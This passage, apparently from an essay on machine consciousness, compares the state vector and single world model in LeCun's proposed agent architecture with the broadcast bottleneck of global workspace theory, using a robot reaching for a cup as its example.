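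The workspace might be spread out in the same way, and the best candidate for its contents is the current state vector. The world model, the cost module and the policy module all receive this vector without sending a query, and the configurator also takes input from perception. There is some selection too, because the configurator prepares perception to extract only what is relevant to the task. When the robot reaches for the cup, the state vector might include the glass and leave out the pattern on the tablecloth.

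This is closer to broadcast than anything the memory module does. But the contents come from perception, with the world model filling in gaps, and LeCun doesn't describe goals, costs or retrieved memories competing with them. The design's bottleneck is its single world model. In a global workspace, every module receives the content that gets through the bottleneck. In LeCun's agent, the robot's view of the cup reaches most of the modules without competing, while the winning plan, with a cost of 4, goes from the actor to the arm.
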